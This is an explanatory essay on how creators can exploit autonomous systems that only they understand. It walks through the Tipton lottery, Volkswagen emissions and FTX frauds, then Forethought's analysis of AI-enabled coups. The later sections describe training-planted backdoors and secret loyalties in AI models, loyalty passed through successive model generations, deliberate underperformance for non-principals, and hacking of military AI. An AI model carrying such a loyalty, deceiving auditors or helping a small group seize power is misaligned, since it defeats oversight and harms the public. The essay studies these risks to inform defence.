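# When only its creators understand an autonomous system: the risk of exploitation and the proposals to limit it

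## What makes an autonomous system opaque, and to whom

An autonomous system is software or a machine that takes consequential actions without a person approving each one. Such systems move money, trade shares, write computer code and make purchases for their owners. Many are hard for outsiders to understand, and sometimes the only people who understand a system are its creators, the small group who designed, built or maintain it. The creators may then exploit the system, meaning they use their knowledge of it for their own gain against the people who rely on it. People who take this risk seriously disagree about the remedy, and some doubt that creators understand the most complex systems well enough to have an advantage.

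Autonomy comes in degrees. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a highly autonomous agent as one that decides and executes on its own, and an agent with low autonomy as one that often pauses for approval. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses a scale from A.0, where a system can act only as the person in charge dictates, to A.5, where it performs every task without oversight. A system can be highly autonomous without being intelligent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, and a program that runs calculations unsupervised in the background can be highly autonomous while having very little agency.

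A smart contract is a simple system with a lot of autonomy. It is a program on a blockchain (a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly), and it moves money or other assets automatically when its conditions are met. According to *Introduction to smart contracts*, on the Ethereum blockchain's website, no user controls such a program once it is on the network; it runs as programmed. The page gives the example of a contract that holds money for a child until a certain date. If the child tries to withdraw the money early, nothing happens, and there is no trustee to ask for an exception. Several smart contracts together can manage the funds and apply the rules of an organization, known as a decentralized autonomous organization or DAO. Its members usually vote with tokens, and those who hold more tokens have more votes.

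A trading program sends buy and sell orders to an exchange, following rules its owner has set or patterns it has learned from past prices. The owner sees the results and can switch the program off, but does not approve each order. An AI agent can do a wider range of tasks. It is an AI model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents as pursuing goals "with little to no human oversight".

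An outsider who wants to know why one of these systems did something faces different obstacles depending on the system. The contract's code may be public and only a page long. The firm that owns the trading program probably keeps the code secret. The AI agent's decision rules came out of training, so nobody wrote them.

### Opacity as a relation between a system and a person

The usual starting point is a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, written for computer simulations in science. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a given time if X does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements" in it. Calling something "opaque" therefore has meaning only when the process, the person and the time are all specified. A trading program can be opaque to the firm's clients and clear to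 the engineer who wrote it. If she leaves and takes her notes, the program becomes opaque to the firm as well, even though its code is unchanged.

Humphreys also defines a stronger kind of opacity. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. He thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or follow in practice.

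The word "all" makes even the weaker notion very demanding. The engineer's program surely relies on other people's libraries that she has never read. Taken literally, the definition makes nearly every modern system opaque to nearly everyone, including its creators, so it no longer separates insiders from outsiders. A more practical reading, on which a system is opaque to a person who cannot find out why it does what it does, works better for the question of exploitation, because someone who does not know the answer but could look it up does not depend on the creators for it.

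How much a person needs to know about a system depends on what she wants the knowledge for. Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* compares a molecular biologist who uses AI to predict cancer with a computer scientist who has to check that the same system is reliable. A general description of the system's functions will probably satisfy the biologist. The computer scientist may need the algorithms, the program text and even details of the hardware. A depositor in a smart contract needs more than the biologist but less than the computer scientist, because she only has to know every condition under which her money can leave.

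Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some cases of opacity in simulation and machine learning neither arise from people's limits nor respond to efforts to overcome those limits. If he is right, no amount of training or access would make some systems transparent. The relational definition can still describe these systems as opaque to everybody, but it does not explain why they are.

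In *Deep opacity in AI*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2025) classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge of the system. In shallow opacity, the users or the people affected do not know what the system does, but the institution that runs it knows or could find out. For example, a bank turns down a credit card application, says that "the system has decided", and does not disclose the reasons. Standard or "black box" opacity affects the experts too. Programmers who train a neural network cannot really say how it arrived at the patterns it learned. In deep opacity, the experts cannot possibly know what the system might do.

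Müller's argument for the deep kind of opacity is narrower than the label suggests, because it concerns data and privacy. An analyst can establish what a given method extracts from a dataset today, but not what a future method will extract or what combining the dataset with another will reveal. After several seemingly anonymous databases were made public, someone found a way to identify the people in them. This is a good reason to distrust promises of anonymity, but it does not show that the inner workings of an AI model are unknowable. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) does claim that any system based on neural networks is opaque both in practice and in principle. However, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that philosophers still disagree about which features of these networks make them opaque and in what sense.

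Shallow opacity is the kind that most clearly favours creators, because it leaves them on the informed side. (Where a system is opaque to everyone, some argue, the creators' advantage disappears.)

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* identifies three sources of opacity, which Facchini and Termine restate. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third is the nature of machine learning, which at the scale of real applications produces structures too large and strange for a human mind to follow. These sources call for different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy, and a course or a hired expert makes up for a lack of training, but neither does much to explain a model with billions of learned numbers. A system can also be opaque for more than one of these reasons. If a firm publishes the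 code of its trading program, most of its clients still cannot read it.

### Who understands it, who can change it, who can check it

Discussions of opaque systems often treat three questions as one: who understands the system; who controls it, meaning who can change, direct or stop it; and who can check what it does, or how its creators built it, against a specification. A specification is a document that states what the system is meant to do and how it is built, in enough detail to allow that comparison.

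*Upgradeability Is a Bug* (ConsenSys Diligence, 2019) gives an example of a system that both parties understand and can check, but neither can change. One person invites another to put money into an investment and promises to pay. With only that promise, the investor has to wonder whether the other person will run off with the money. So they put the deal into a smart contract. The investor can read the code, Ethereum will execute exactly that code, and the contract's author cannot change it.

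Developers often make a smart contract upgradeable so that they can fix bugs, usually by using a proxy. Users send their requests to the proxy, a small program that passes each request to a second program containing the working rules. *Upgrading smart contracts* explains that the proxy never changes, but whoever has the right to do so can point it to a different second program. Users then get different rules while still dealing with the same proxy.

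After this change the investor still understands the code and can check it, but only the author controls it, and the check is good only until the author's next upgrade. A careful reader will see the proxy and know what it allows, but she must again trust the author's word. The security firm Neodyme describes a similar arrangement on Solana, another blockchain, where each upgradeable program has an "upgrade authority" that can replace it at will. The authority may be one person with a cryptographic key, a group whose members must sign together, or a DAO. Any of these could replace a currency exchange with a program whose only function is to send all the deposits to the upgrader.

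People with no special knowledge of a system can also gain control of it. In 2022 one person collected enough voting tokens to take over Build Finance DAO, and then drained its cryptocurrency. An auditor can also check a system without understanding much about it. For example, she can compare every order a trading program placed with the limits in its specification without knowing why the program placed any of them.

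Even a system's creators can lose the ability to check it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) reports that the leading AI developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems internally, and that the human operators may struggle to understand and verify this oversight.

### The parts of an AI model

The AI models behind today's agents are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Numbers called weights record those strengths and determine how the model behaves. The developer runs the network on many examples, called training data, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage of training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes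 weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In later stages the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises others.

A trained network's file contains numerical weights, not rules. The weights determine what the network computes from any input, but a person who reads them can understand almost nothing about the network.

Facchini and Termine list several ways in which the training data itself can be opaque. The developer may withhold the data, or there may be too much of it, in too many formats, for anyone to check. The system may have learned in an open environment such as the web, where it is practically impossible to work out afterwards what influenced it. Or the developer may have converted the data into a numerical form that people cannot read or turn back into the original. Only withholding the data clearly gives the developer an advantage over everyone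 else.

A finished product usually also includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the company offering the product places before whatever the user types. Users often cannot see it. The company can rewrite it in minutes, so changing the product's behaviour this way is much cheaper than retraining the model to change its weights.

How much outsiders can learn about a system depends on their access to it. Most people who use a commercial model have black-box access, which means they can send it inputs and see its outputs, but not its internals or training data. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run, study and alter it, though the developer may still keep the training data private. AI companies also use some systems only internally. Outsiders do not have even black-box access to these, and Bengio and colleagues say the public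 knows especially little about them.

### How private knowledge turns into gain

The most deliberate method is a planted function, which the creators build in and leave out of the description they give everyone else. Often it is a backdoor, a hidden feature that lets anyone who knows about it gain access or trigger an effect that others cannot. In ordinary software, this might be a password that only the author knows. An AI model can acquire a backdoor in training if someone slips in examples that pair a rare phrase with some unusual behaviour. The model then behaves normally until a user supplies the phrase, and an inspector has no line of code to find. A related worry is a secret loyalty, a model's undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group, which might not need a password.

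Creators can also profit from a weakness they did not plant. Suppose an engineer notices a mistake in a smart contract that would let anyone withdraw too much, and instead of reporting it she waits until the contract holds more money. Security specialists call a flaw a "zero-day" when the system's provider does not yet know about it, but in this case someone on the provider's side knows while the users don't. Such cases are presumably harder to prove than a planted function, because the engineer can say she never noticed the mistake. Her advantage is also less secure, since a stranger may find the flaw before she uses it.

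Someone who can predict what a system will do can exploit it even if it has no backdoor or flaw. A trading program, for example, might sell a large holding whenever the price falls below a certain level. A person who knows that level can sell just before the program does and buy back at a lower price afterwards. Similarly, if an AI agent chooses suppliers for a company, a supplier who knows exactly how it weighs price against delivery time can design a bid that narrowly wins. In both cases the system does precisely what its owner wants, so even a perfect check against the specification would find nothing wrong, though it might well find a backdoor or a flaw.

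The broadest claim is that creators will tend to exploit systems that only they understand. A more alarming version, specific to advanced AI, is that a small group could use such systems to seize power. Others reply that nobody, including the creators, understands the most complex systems well enough to have an advantage. One proposed remedy is to keep systems simple and build them from common design patterns, which are standard, widely known solutions to recurring design problems. Another is to have creators publish full specifications. The rival proposal is to restrict the knowledge to a trusted few or to official inspectors.

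## The case that creators exploit what only they understand

The argument that creators will exploit a system only they understand has four premises:

1. Many people depend on the system.
2. Few people understand it, and most of those few helped to build or maintain it.
3. Those few can use what they know to profit at the expense of the people who depend on the system.
4. The people who depend on it cannot detect the profit, or cannot detect it in time.

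These premises give creators an opportunity to exploit such systems. The conclusion that they will tend to do so also assumes that enough people who can steal safely will steal. This can be true even if most programmers are honest. If a thousand systems offer the opportunity and one group of creators in a hundred takes it, there will be ten frauds, and nobody who depends on one of the thousand systems can tell whether it is among the ten.

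### Danaher and Pasquale on those who understand

The philosopher John Danaher makes part of this argument in *The Threat of Algocracy*. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government organised around computer algorithms, which collect and sort the information behind public decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. A tax agency, for example, might let an algorithm search financial records and choose whom to audit. Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing people's ability to do either. His argument would hold even if every programmer were honest and the algorithm identified tax evaders perfectly.

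Danaher considers the objection that the real threat comes from the elite who program the algorithms. He replies that such systems can outgrow the programmers' understanding too, because each new algorithm works together with many others that different teams wrote. And if the programmers do understand the system, giving them political authority is itself a problem, which he calls the threat of epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. He sees the same elite as a problem for human review of algorithms' decisions, because an ordinary citizen or a court would need experts to explain the system and would rarely have the confidence to challenge them.

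Danaher supports the premise that few people understand these systems, though he adds that sometimes nobody does. He does not claim that those few will profit. He mentions in a footnote that David Estlund, the philosopher whose work on epistocracy he builds on, also thinks people may reasonably reject such an elite because they are suspicious of it. Danaher leaves aside those arguments, which are the closest to a worry about exploitation.

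*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, brings the two worries closer together by arguing that opacity makes government illegitimate only through the violations of the public's rights that result from it. Fraud by insiders would presumably be one such violation.

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale is more concerned with secrecy. Danaher cites his book *The Black Box Society* (2015) on the laws that keep many algorithms hidden, either as trade secrets or because government agencies fear that people would game them. The elite in the book is made up of financial and internet companies rather than individual engineers. Pasquale's work is mainly relevant to the premise about detection, since a company that can legally withhold its code can also withhold the evidence of what the code does. Pasquale and Danielle Citron have proposed that regulators oversee the algorithms behind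 credit scores and that the public be able to see how they work. They accept that some people might then try to game the scores, but see no credible evidence that this would happen.

Neither writer's argument depends on evidence that an insider has actually exploited a system. That evidence comes from the courts, where three cases have left unusually detailed records.

### The lottery number generators

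Eddie Tipton worked for the Multi-State Lottery Association, a nonprofit in Iowa that distributes lottery games across the United States. According to CBS News, he wrote the software that picked random winning numbers for games in 37 state and territorial lotteries. He was also the association's information security director, and its rules barred him from playing.

Tipton added code that made the numbers predictable when a draw met three conditions. The draw had to fall on one of three dates in the year, on one of two days of the week, and after a certain time of day, The Gazette reported from a criminal complaint. At all other times the generator worked properly. In Wisconsin, the extra code went in after a security firm had examined and approved the generator, according to Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot rigging scandal*.

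Only Tipton seems to have known how the code worked, but he needed other people to buy tickets and collect prizes. In December 2007 his friend Robert Rhodes visited him in Iowa, and Tipton gave him index cards with numbers to play. One set won the Wisconsin Megabucks draw of December 29. The two men split $783,257.72, according to Courthouse News. (Some press reports describe a $2 million jackpot, which was presumably the advertised prize.) Tipton proposed another Wisconsin draw in 2010. Rhodes was reluctant to take the risk again but agreed, then backed out at the last minute. In *Criminal Complaint* (2016), the Wisconsin investigator Dorinda Freymiller accused both men of racketeering over those three years.

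Some arithmetic explains why a few index cards were worth so much. In a game where players choose 6 numbers from 49, the number of possible draws is

(49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45 × 44) ÷ (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 13,983,816.

Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and the jackpot is $783,257, ignoring tax, smaller prizes and the chance of sharing the jackpot. An ordinary ticket is then worth about 5.6 cents on average. If an insider can narrow the draw to 300 combinations, he can buy all of them for $300 and is certain to win. Each of his tickets is worth about $2,600 on average, because its chance of winning is about 46,600 times that of an ordinary ticket.

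An insider could also profit from much vaguer knowledge. At that jackpot, buying every remaining combination is profitable as long as fewer than 783,257 remain, so the insider only has to rule out about 94 percent of the possible draws. But buying half a million tickets would attract attention, which an insider who bought only 300 could avoid.

The conditions in Tipton's code also made the fraud hard to detect from the results. The code could rig a draw on only three dates a year, and each date had a two-in-seven chance of falling on the right weekday, so any one game averaged 0.86 rigged draws a year. A statistician testing years of winning numbers would have had hundreds of honest draws and only a handful of rigged ones, and the rigged numbers looked as random as the rest.

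Investigators uncovered the scheme through a prize that nobody managed to collect. Midpage's *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton* (2017), a summary of the Iowa Supreme Court's ruling, gives the sequence. A ticket bought in Des Moines on December 23, 2010 won $16.5 million. In November 2011 investigators learned of a man who had come forward as a decoy winner. A trust claimed the prize on December 29, 2011 and withdrew the claim four weeks later. In October 2014 investigators released the store's video and audio of the purchase, and a tip from Maine identified the buyer as Tipton. Prosecutors charged him in January 2015, seven years after the Wisconsin jackpot.

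At that point prosecutors still had no rigged code as evidence. The association had wiped or discarded its older machines, and prosecutors argued that Tipton had used a program that erased itself. A jury convicted him anyway, and months later his lawyer still called the allegations "all speculation". Then Wisconsin authorities recovered the generator from the 2007 draw. Examiners recreated the conditions of past draws and obtained "the very same 'winning numbers'", according to an investigator's affidavit quoted in the ABA Journal article *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged*.

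The Iowa Supreme Court overturned the conviction in June 2017 because investigators had taken too long. By then, Tipton had agreed to plead guilty to ongoing criminal conduct over other jackpots, according to the Associated Press' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* (2017). He admitted in court that he had tampered with the generators so that accomplices could claim prizes in Colorado and elsewhere. The Gazette reported that a judge sent him to prison and ordered him to repay $2.2 million for the scheme, which covered five states.

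### Volkswagen's emissions software

Many more people were involved in Volkswagen's fraud. The main record is the company's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice, whose statement of facts Volkswagen accepted as true. In 2006 Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market. Their supervisors realised that the company could not build one that both met new limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, and attracted enough buyers. So the engineers wrote software to cheat the emissions test.

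Regulators tested cars on laboratory rollers, following a published sequence of speeds. The software recognised that sequence and switched the engine to a mode that met the limits. On the road it used a mode that made the emission controls much less effective, and some cars emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount. When cars with larger engines were not being tested, similar software injected less of the fluid that cleans the exhaust. That allowed a smaller fluid tank, a bigger trunk and longer intervals between services, all of which helped to sell cars.

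At least six supervisors knew, as did the engineers under them and some employees of an outside software company. Several engineers objected in 2006. That November, a supervisor listened to their objections, decided to go ahead, and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.

In 2012 some cars began to break down, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode on ordinary roads. They explained this to two more senior supervisors, each of whom told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. The engineers then improved the software's ability to detect tests by having it also check the angle of the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is tested on rollers. During routine maintenance, Volkswagen installed the new version in cars already in use and told customers that the update was an improvement.

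The deception lasted from about May 2006 to November 2015. It covered about 590,000 vehicles in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The $4.3 billion consists of a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Volkswagen also agreed to spend about $11 billion on compensation for buyers and a fund to reduce nitrogen oxide pollution.

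Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy without seeing any of the software, by measuring the exhaust of three diesel cars as they drove on the road. Two emitted up to about 40 times the laboratory limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. For more than a year, they gave California's regulator false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical faults, and offered repairs that did not address the cause.

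The regulators ran more tests, asked increasingly specific questions and threatened not to certify the 2016 models. Supervisors approved a script to continue the concealment at a meeting with the California regulator on August 19, 2015. At the meeting, one employee ignored the instructions and explained that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen admitted to the cheating software two weeks later but kept denying that its larger engines contained any.

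### Alameda's exemption at FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried and others opened in 2019. Customers could trade with borrowed money. If a customer's collateral fell too low for the size of their bets, FTX's software automatically sold their positions before the losses could spread to everyone else. Bankman-Fried promoted this software as a reason to trust the exchange. In May 2022 he told Congress that it was "safe, tested and conservative", according to the Cyprus Mail's *How a secret software change allowed FTX to use client money* (2022).

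Bankman-Fried also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm that was a customer of FTX. In its *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator, alleged that FTX's code exempted only Alameda from ever having its positions liquidated. An "allow negative flag" let Alameda complete trades without the assets to pay for them, and it could withdraw what it borrowed. Its orders also arrived several milliseconds ahead of other customers' orders, a considerable advantage in high-speed trading. These were allegations, though a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried on much the same facts.

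Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, testified at the trial that he and Bankman-Fried had built these privileges into the code. The privileges gave Alameda a $65 billion line of credit, Judge Barrington Parker (2026) recounted in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*. The money came from customers, and some of their deposits had gone straight into Alameda's bank accounts because FTX had none of its own when it opened. Alameda and Bankman-Fried spent customers' money on risky investments, real estate and political donations. When lenders recalled their loans in 2022, Alameda repaid them with several billion dollars more of customers' money.

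According to the CFTC, only a small circle of insiders knew. By the middle of 2022, FTX's internal ledgers showed that Alameda owed about $8 billion in ordinary currency, more than FTX had earned in total. On Bankman-Fried's instructions, executives moved the debt to an account that did not carry Alameda's name and that he later called "the weird Korean account".

The arrangement lasted more than three years, until FTX collapsed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission dated the code that let Alameda run a negative balance to about August 2019, with an update around May 2020, according to The Block's *For SBF and FTX, the fraud started from day one*. On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk published an article about a leaked Alameda balance sheet, which consisted largely of a token issued by FTX itself. Four days later, the head of a rival exchange announced that he was selling his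 holdings of the token. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. The trial judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. An appeals court upheld the judgment in June 2026. Bankman-Fried testified that he had not defrauded anyone and had believed that Alameda's assets would cover its debts. Parker explained that this belief would not have been a defence, because taking customers' money under false pretences is fraud even if the taker means to return it.

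### How outsiders found out

Outsiders uncovered all three frauds by noticing the profit or its effects, without first understanding the software. In Iowa, they noticed that someone badly wanted a prize but would not collect it openly. In the Volkswagen case they noticed the exhaust, and at FTX they noticed missing money.

Outsiders therefore exposed the two corporate frauds more by measuring than by understanding, but only when they chose what to measure. Regulators had measured Volkswagen's emissions for years, using a test the company could recognise. FTX's customers could check their balances at any time, but those balances came from FTX's own records, not from a count of what it held. The frauds were exposed when researchers tested the cars on the road and customers asked for their money back, because insiders could not prepare for these tests as easily.

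Measurement also left much unexplained. The road tests showed that something was wrong but not why, and Volkswagen could keep offering innocent explanations for the next 17 months, until an employee who understood the software put an end to them. Prosecutors in Iowa had a suspect and a motive, but the best proof of how the rigging worked came from examiners who recovered the code and ran it. FTX's customers discovered the shortfall when they tried to withdraw money that Alameda had already spent, which was too late for the discovery to serve as a safeguard.

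The lottery fraud is the hardest case to detect from results alone. Each game had less than one rigged draw a year, so the winning numbers contained almost no evidence. Inspecting the code on the machine in use could have exposed the fraud earlier. The security firm had inspected the Wisconsin generator, but only before it was changed.

### How far the cases support a general claim

These cases are known because they failed. Outsiders might uncover half of all such frauds or only one in fifty, and nobody has a good way of finding out which is closer to the truth. Tipton's record suggests that the rate of discovery may be low. Rhodes collected the Wisconsin jackpot and kept his share for years, and the investigation began with a different, much larger prize. If Tipton had stopped after Wisconsin, the fraud might never have been discovered.

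The number of creators who had a similar chance and did not take it is also unknown, because honest conduct seldom produces a court record. The cases show that the argument's premises can all hold at once for years, with losses in the billions, but not how often creators exploit a system. The claim that they "tend to" therefore rests mostly on assumptions about human motives. Those assumptions are not unreasonable, but some creators do object. Engineers at Volkswagen did so twice, in 2006 and again before the company activated the steering-wheel check, and a supervisor overruled them each time.

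Those objections point to a weakness in the way the argument is usually put. None of the three cases involves a person who profited merely from understanding a system better than others. In each, somebody secretly changed the system. The engineers understood the software, but the supervisors had the power to decide what it did. At FTX, Bankman-Fried gave the orders, and Wang and other executives had the features built. Tipton both understood the generator and could alter it. The evidence is therefore strongest against creators who have both private knowledge and unchecked control.

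The hidden features were also simple. One checked the date, another checked the position of a steering wheel, and the third was a setting whose name nearly revealed its purpose. A competent programmer with access to the code in use could probably have understood any of them in an afternoon. Secrecy, rather than complexity, kept the public from understanding these systems. The cases are weaker evidence about systems that stay hard to understand even when outsiders have full access, such as an AI model with a secret loyalty. They are also weaker evidence about published designs that may still conceal something, as many cryptographers suspected of the Dual EC random number standard.

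## The case that advanced AI would let a small group seize power

The lottery, Volkswagen and FTX frauds all depended on helpers, some of whom backed out, objected or eventually told the truth. Anyone who wanted to take over a country would need far more helpers than that. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do the helpers' work instead. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.)

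"AI-Enabled Coups" defines advanced AI as systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. No such system existed when the paper was written in April 2025, but it noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought one plausible within five or ten years. The paper considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the top AI developers the most likely plotters, and it considers established democracies at risk too.

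### The helpers a coup has needed

There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, if they could keep other forces from intervening, but the plotters still had to win those battalions over. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Dictators also depend on troops, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order, go on strike or talk to a journalist.

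AI could supply enough labour to make these people unnecessary. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system that matches a human worker. Each copy could work around the clock, about five times as long as a full-time employee, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. This assumes that the system needs no more computing operations than a human brain does for the same work. If it needs a thousand times as many, the copies would do the work of 5 to 50 million people, which is still a larger workforce than any army.

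### AI workforces loyal to one leader

The most direct way to do without human helpers is to replace them with AI systems that obey one person, which requires no secrecy. Forethought describes three hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI developer replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction, after managers argue that stricter ethical limits would harm productivity. In the second, an army that fears a rival power buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when they conflict. In the third, a popular president replaces civil servants with AI systems that put his directives first, despite officials resigning in protest.

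Davidson and his colleagues do not think AI systems will be this obedient by default. They expect pressure to make the systems follow the law and ethical norms, especially in the army. But a head of state has real authority over the army, so a demand for obedience might not look like an attempt to seize power. It is also hard to write a rule for how a machine should act in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law requires, and an army at war might start using the systems before such a rule is written.

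An AI workforce of this kind would remove the risk that people refuse orders during a coup. A general who relies on soldiers has to consider that they may refuse an order to surround a parliament. After the coup, strikes would also achieve little if AI systems did the work, and the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped him.

Only the early parts of this step have happened, and an army that could stage a coup without human soldiers is still a forecast. Companies already sell AI agents for office work. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) advertises "AI teammates" that notice unfinished tasks, offer to take them on and bring people in when a decision needs human judgment. Armed forces use leading AI models on classified networks and to help choose targets.

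### What a secret loyalty is

Unless a system's loyalty is open, people can't object to it before anyone installs the system. Kwon and colleagues' *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) calls the beneficiary of a secret loyalty the principal, which might be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company. The paper counts a loyalty as secret if nobody has disclosed it to the model's operators, auditors or users. The loyalty must also be intentional, as Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* makes explicit in its summary of the paper.

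Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects what the model does. It runs from a fixed trigger, such as a password, to a model that continually judges for itself whether the situation offers an opportunity. Action breadth is the range of things the model may then do, from a single pre-set action to whatever it thinks would help the principal most. Suppose, for example, that an AI agent handles a company's purchases and is secretly loyal to the owner of one supplier:

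| | One pre-set action | Actions the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed trigger** | It approves any invoice that carries a certain code. | Once it sees the code, it favours the supplier in any way it can. |
| **The agent judges when to act** | When a decision is close enough that nobody will ask questions, it recommends the supplier. | It looks for chances to help the owner in every task, and decides how. |

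Tipton's lottery code was narrow on both dimensions, since it checked the date and time and then did one thing. A human spy is broad on both. An ordinary backdoor resembles the top row of the table, but it usually works for anyone who knows the trigger, whereas a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary.

Lamerton and colleagues' *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) gives a statistical definition of the narrow kind. Call the principal A and the private activation condition c, and compare the altered model with the baseline model from which it was made. The altered model has a narrow secret loyalty if

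P(output favours A | c, altered model) > P(output favours A | c, baseline model),

and if this difference disappears whenever c is absent. Lamerton and colleagues also require that someone installed the loyalty before the model's release, that the model does not reveal it and that it does harm when active. The principal in their experiment was a politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician when acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even where that meant violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary helpful assistant.

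Such a loyalty is hard to come across by chance because, by definition, it is active only under a particular condition. Suppose the condition occurs in one conversation in 100,000 and an auditor reads 1,000 conversations at random. The probability that she sees even one in which the loyalty is active is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 percent. Real auditors do not pick conversations at random, and this calculation does not measure how well they do with better methods and more access.

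Narrow secret loyalties therefore exist, at least in the laboratory. Kwon and colleagues report that black-box audits have failed to detect experimental versions in open-weight models. It is not known whether anyone could use present methods to give a model a broad loyalty, the kind that matters most for a coup.

### How a secret loyalty could reach an army

An army that buys autonomous weapons will test them first, and the developer's own staff might notice if something were wrong. Secret loyalties threaten both checks. In the scenario that worries Forethought most, the head of an AI company replaces its researchers with AI systems that openly obey him. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes this loyalty on to the next. Eventually these systems help design weapons for the army. The army's tests may then come too late, because systems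 already loyal to him can put great effort into helping the weapons pass.

Davidson and his colleagues did not think anyone could easily do this in 2025. Deception by AI models was basic and easy to discover, and giving a prominent model a secret loyalty took so much technical work that other people would probably have noticed. They accept that detection methods will improve, but worry that auditors may not benefit enough, either because the company has more capable AI than they do or because it does not show them the model's internals and training data.

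In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Davidson places the danger at the point when AI matches human experts in AI research. AI systems already write much of the code at the leading developers and do a growing share of the work on their own successors, so AI research is closer to being automated than it was in 2025. But no one has publicly shown a secret loyalty passing through several generations of models and into a weapon.

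### Exclusive access to the most capable systems

Forethought expects access to advanced AI to become much less equal, both between AI developers and inside them. This matters because a plotter's opponents could use AI too, and if everyone had equally capable systems, rival groups could keep each other in check much as they do now.

High costs may reduce the number of leading developers. One estimate puts the largest training run at more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and data centres could cost hundreds of billions. The first developer to automate AI research might also pull far ahead of the rest, or a government might merge the leading developers into a single national project. Within each developer, security rules will probably keep most staff from using the most dangerous capabilities. A chief executive can still demand unrestricted access by citing productivity, and a head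 of state can cite national security. Once AI systems do the research, few other people will have a work-related reason to use the best models.

Someone with exclusive access to advanced AI would have several ways to take power, some of which would work even if the army had no autonomous weapons. He could have AI systems design drones and run the factories that build them. Raising a private army has always been slow and visible because it takes many people, any of whom might report it, and an automated factory would have no such witnesses. If the army did have autonomous weapons, he could try to hack them. This is more plausible if one developer's AI designed most of the weapons, because they would probably share the same weaknesses. He could also use AI to support a conventional coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a group of officers hacks the AI adviser that most of the military relies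 on, so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

In 2025, developers already used their models internally for months before releasing them, so a small number of people regularly had better AI than the public. That lead did not give them much military power. Forethought predicts that it will once AI research speeds up enough for a few months to make an enormous difference in capability.

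### How the risks reinforce one another

Forethought considers each of these developments dangerous, and more so in combination. Volkswagen's engineers objected to the cheating software, but AI systems working as engineers and obeying one executive would not object if he told them to install a secret loyalty. Exclusive access to the best AI would help him hide the loyalty from auditors, and a head of state with such access could ask the AI how to get obedient systems into the army. A secret loyalty can also produce exclusive access, because the model does its best work for the person it is loyal to, deliberately does worse work for everyone else, and gives his opponents bad advice.

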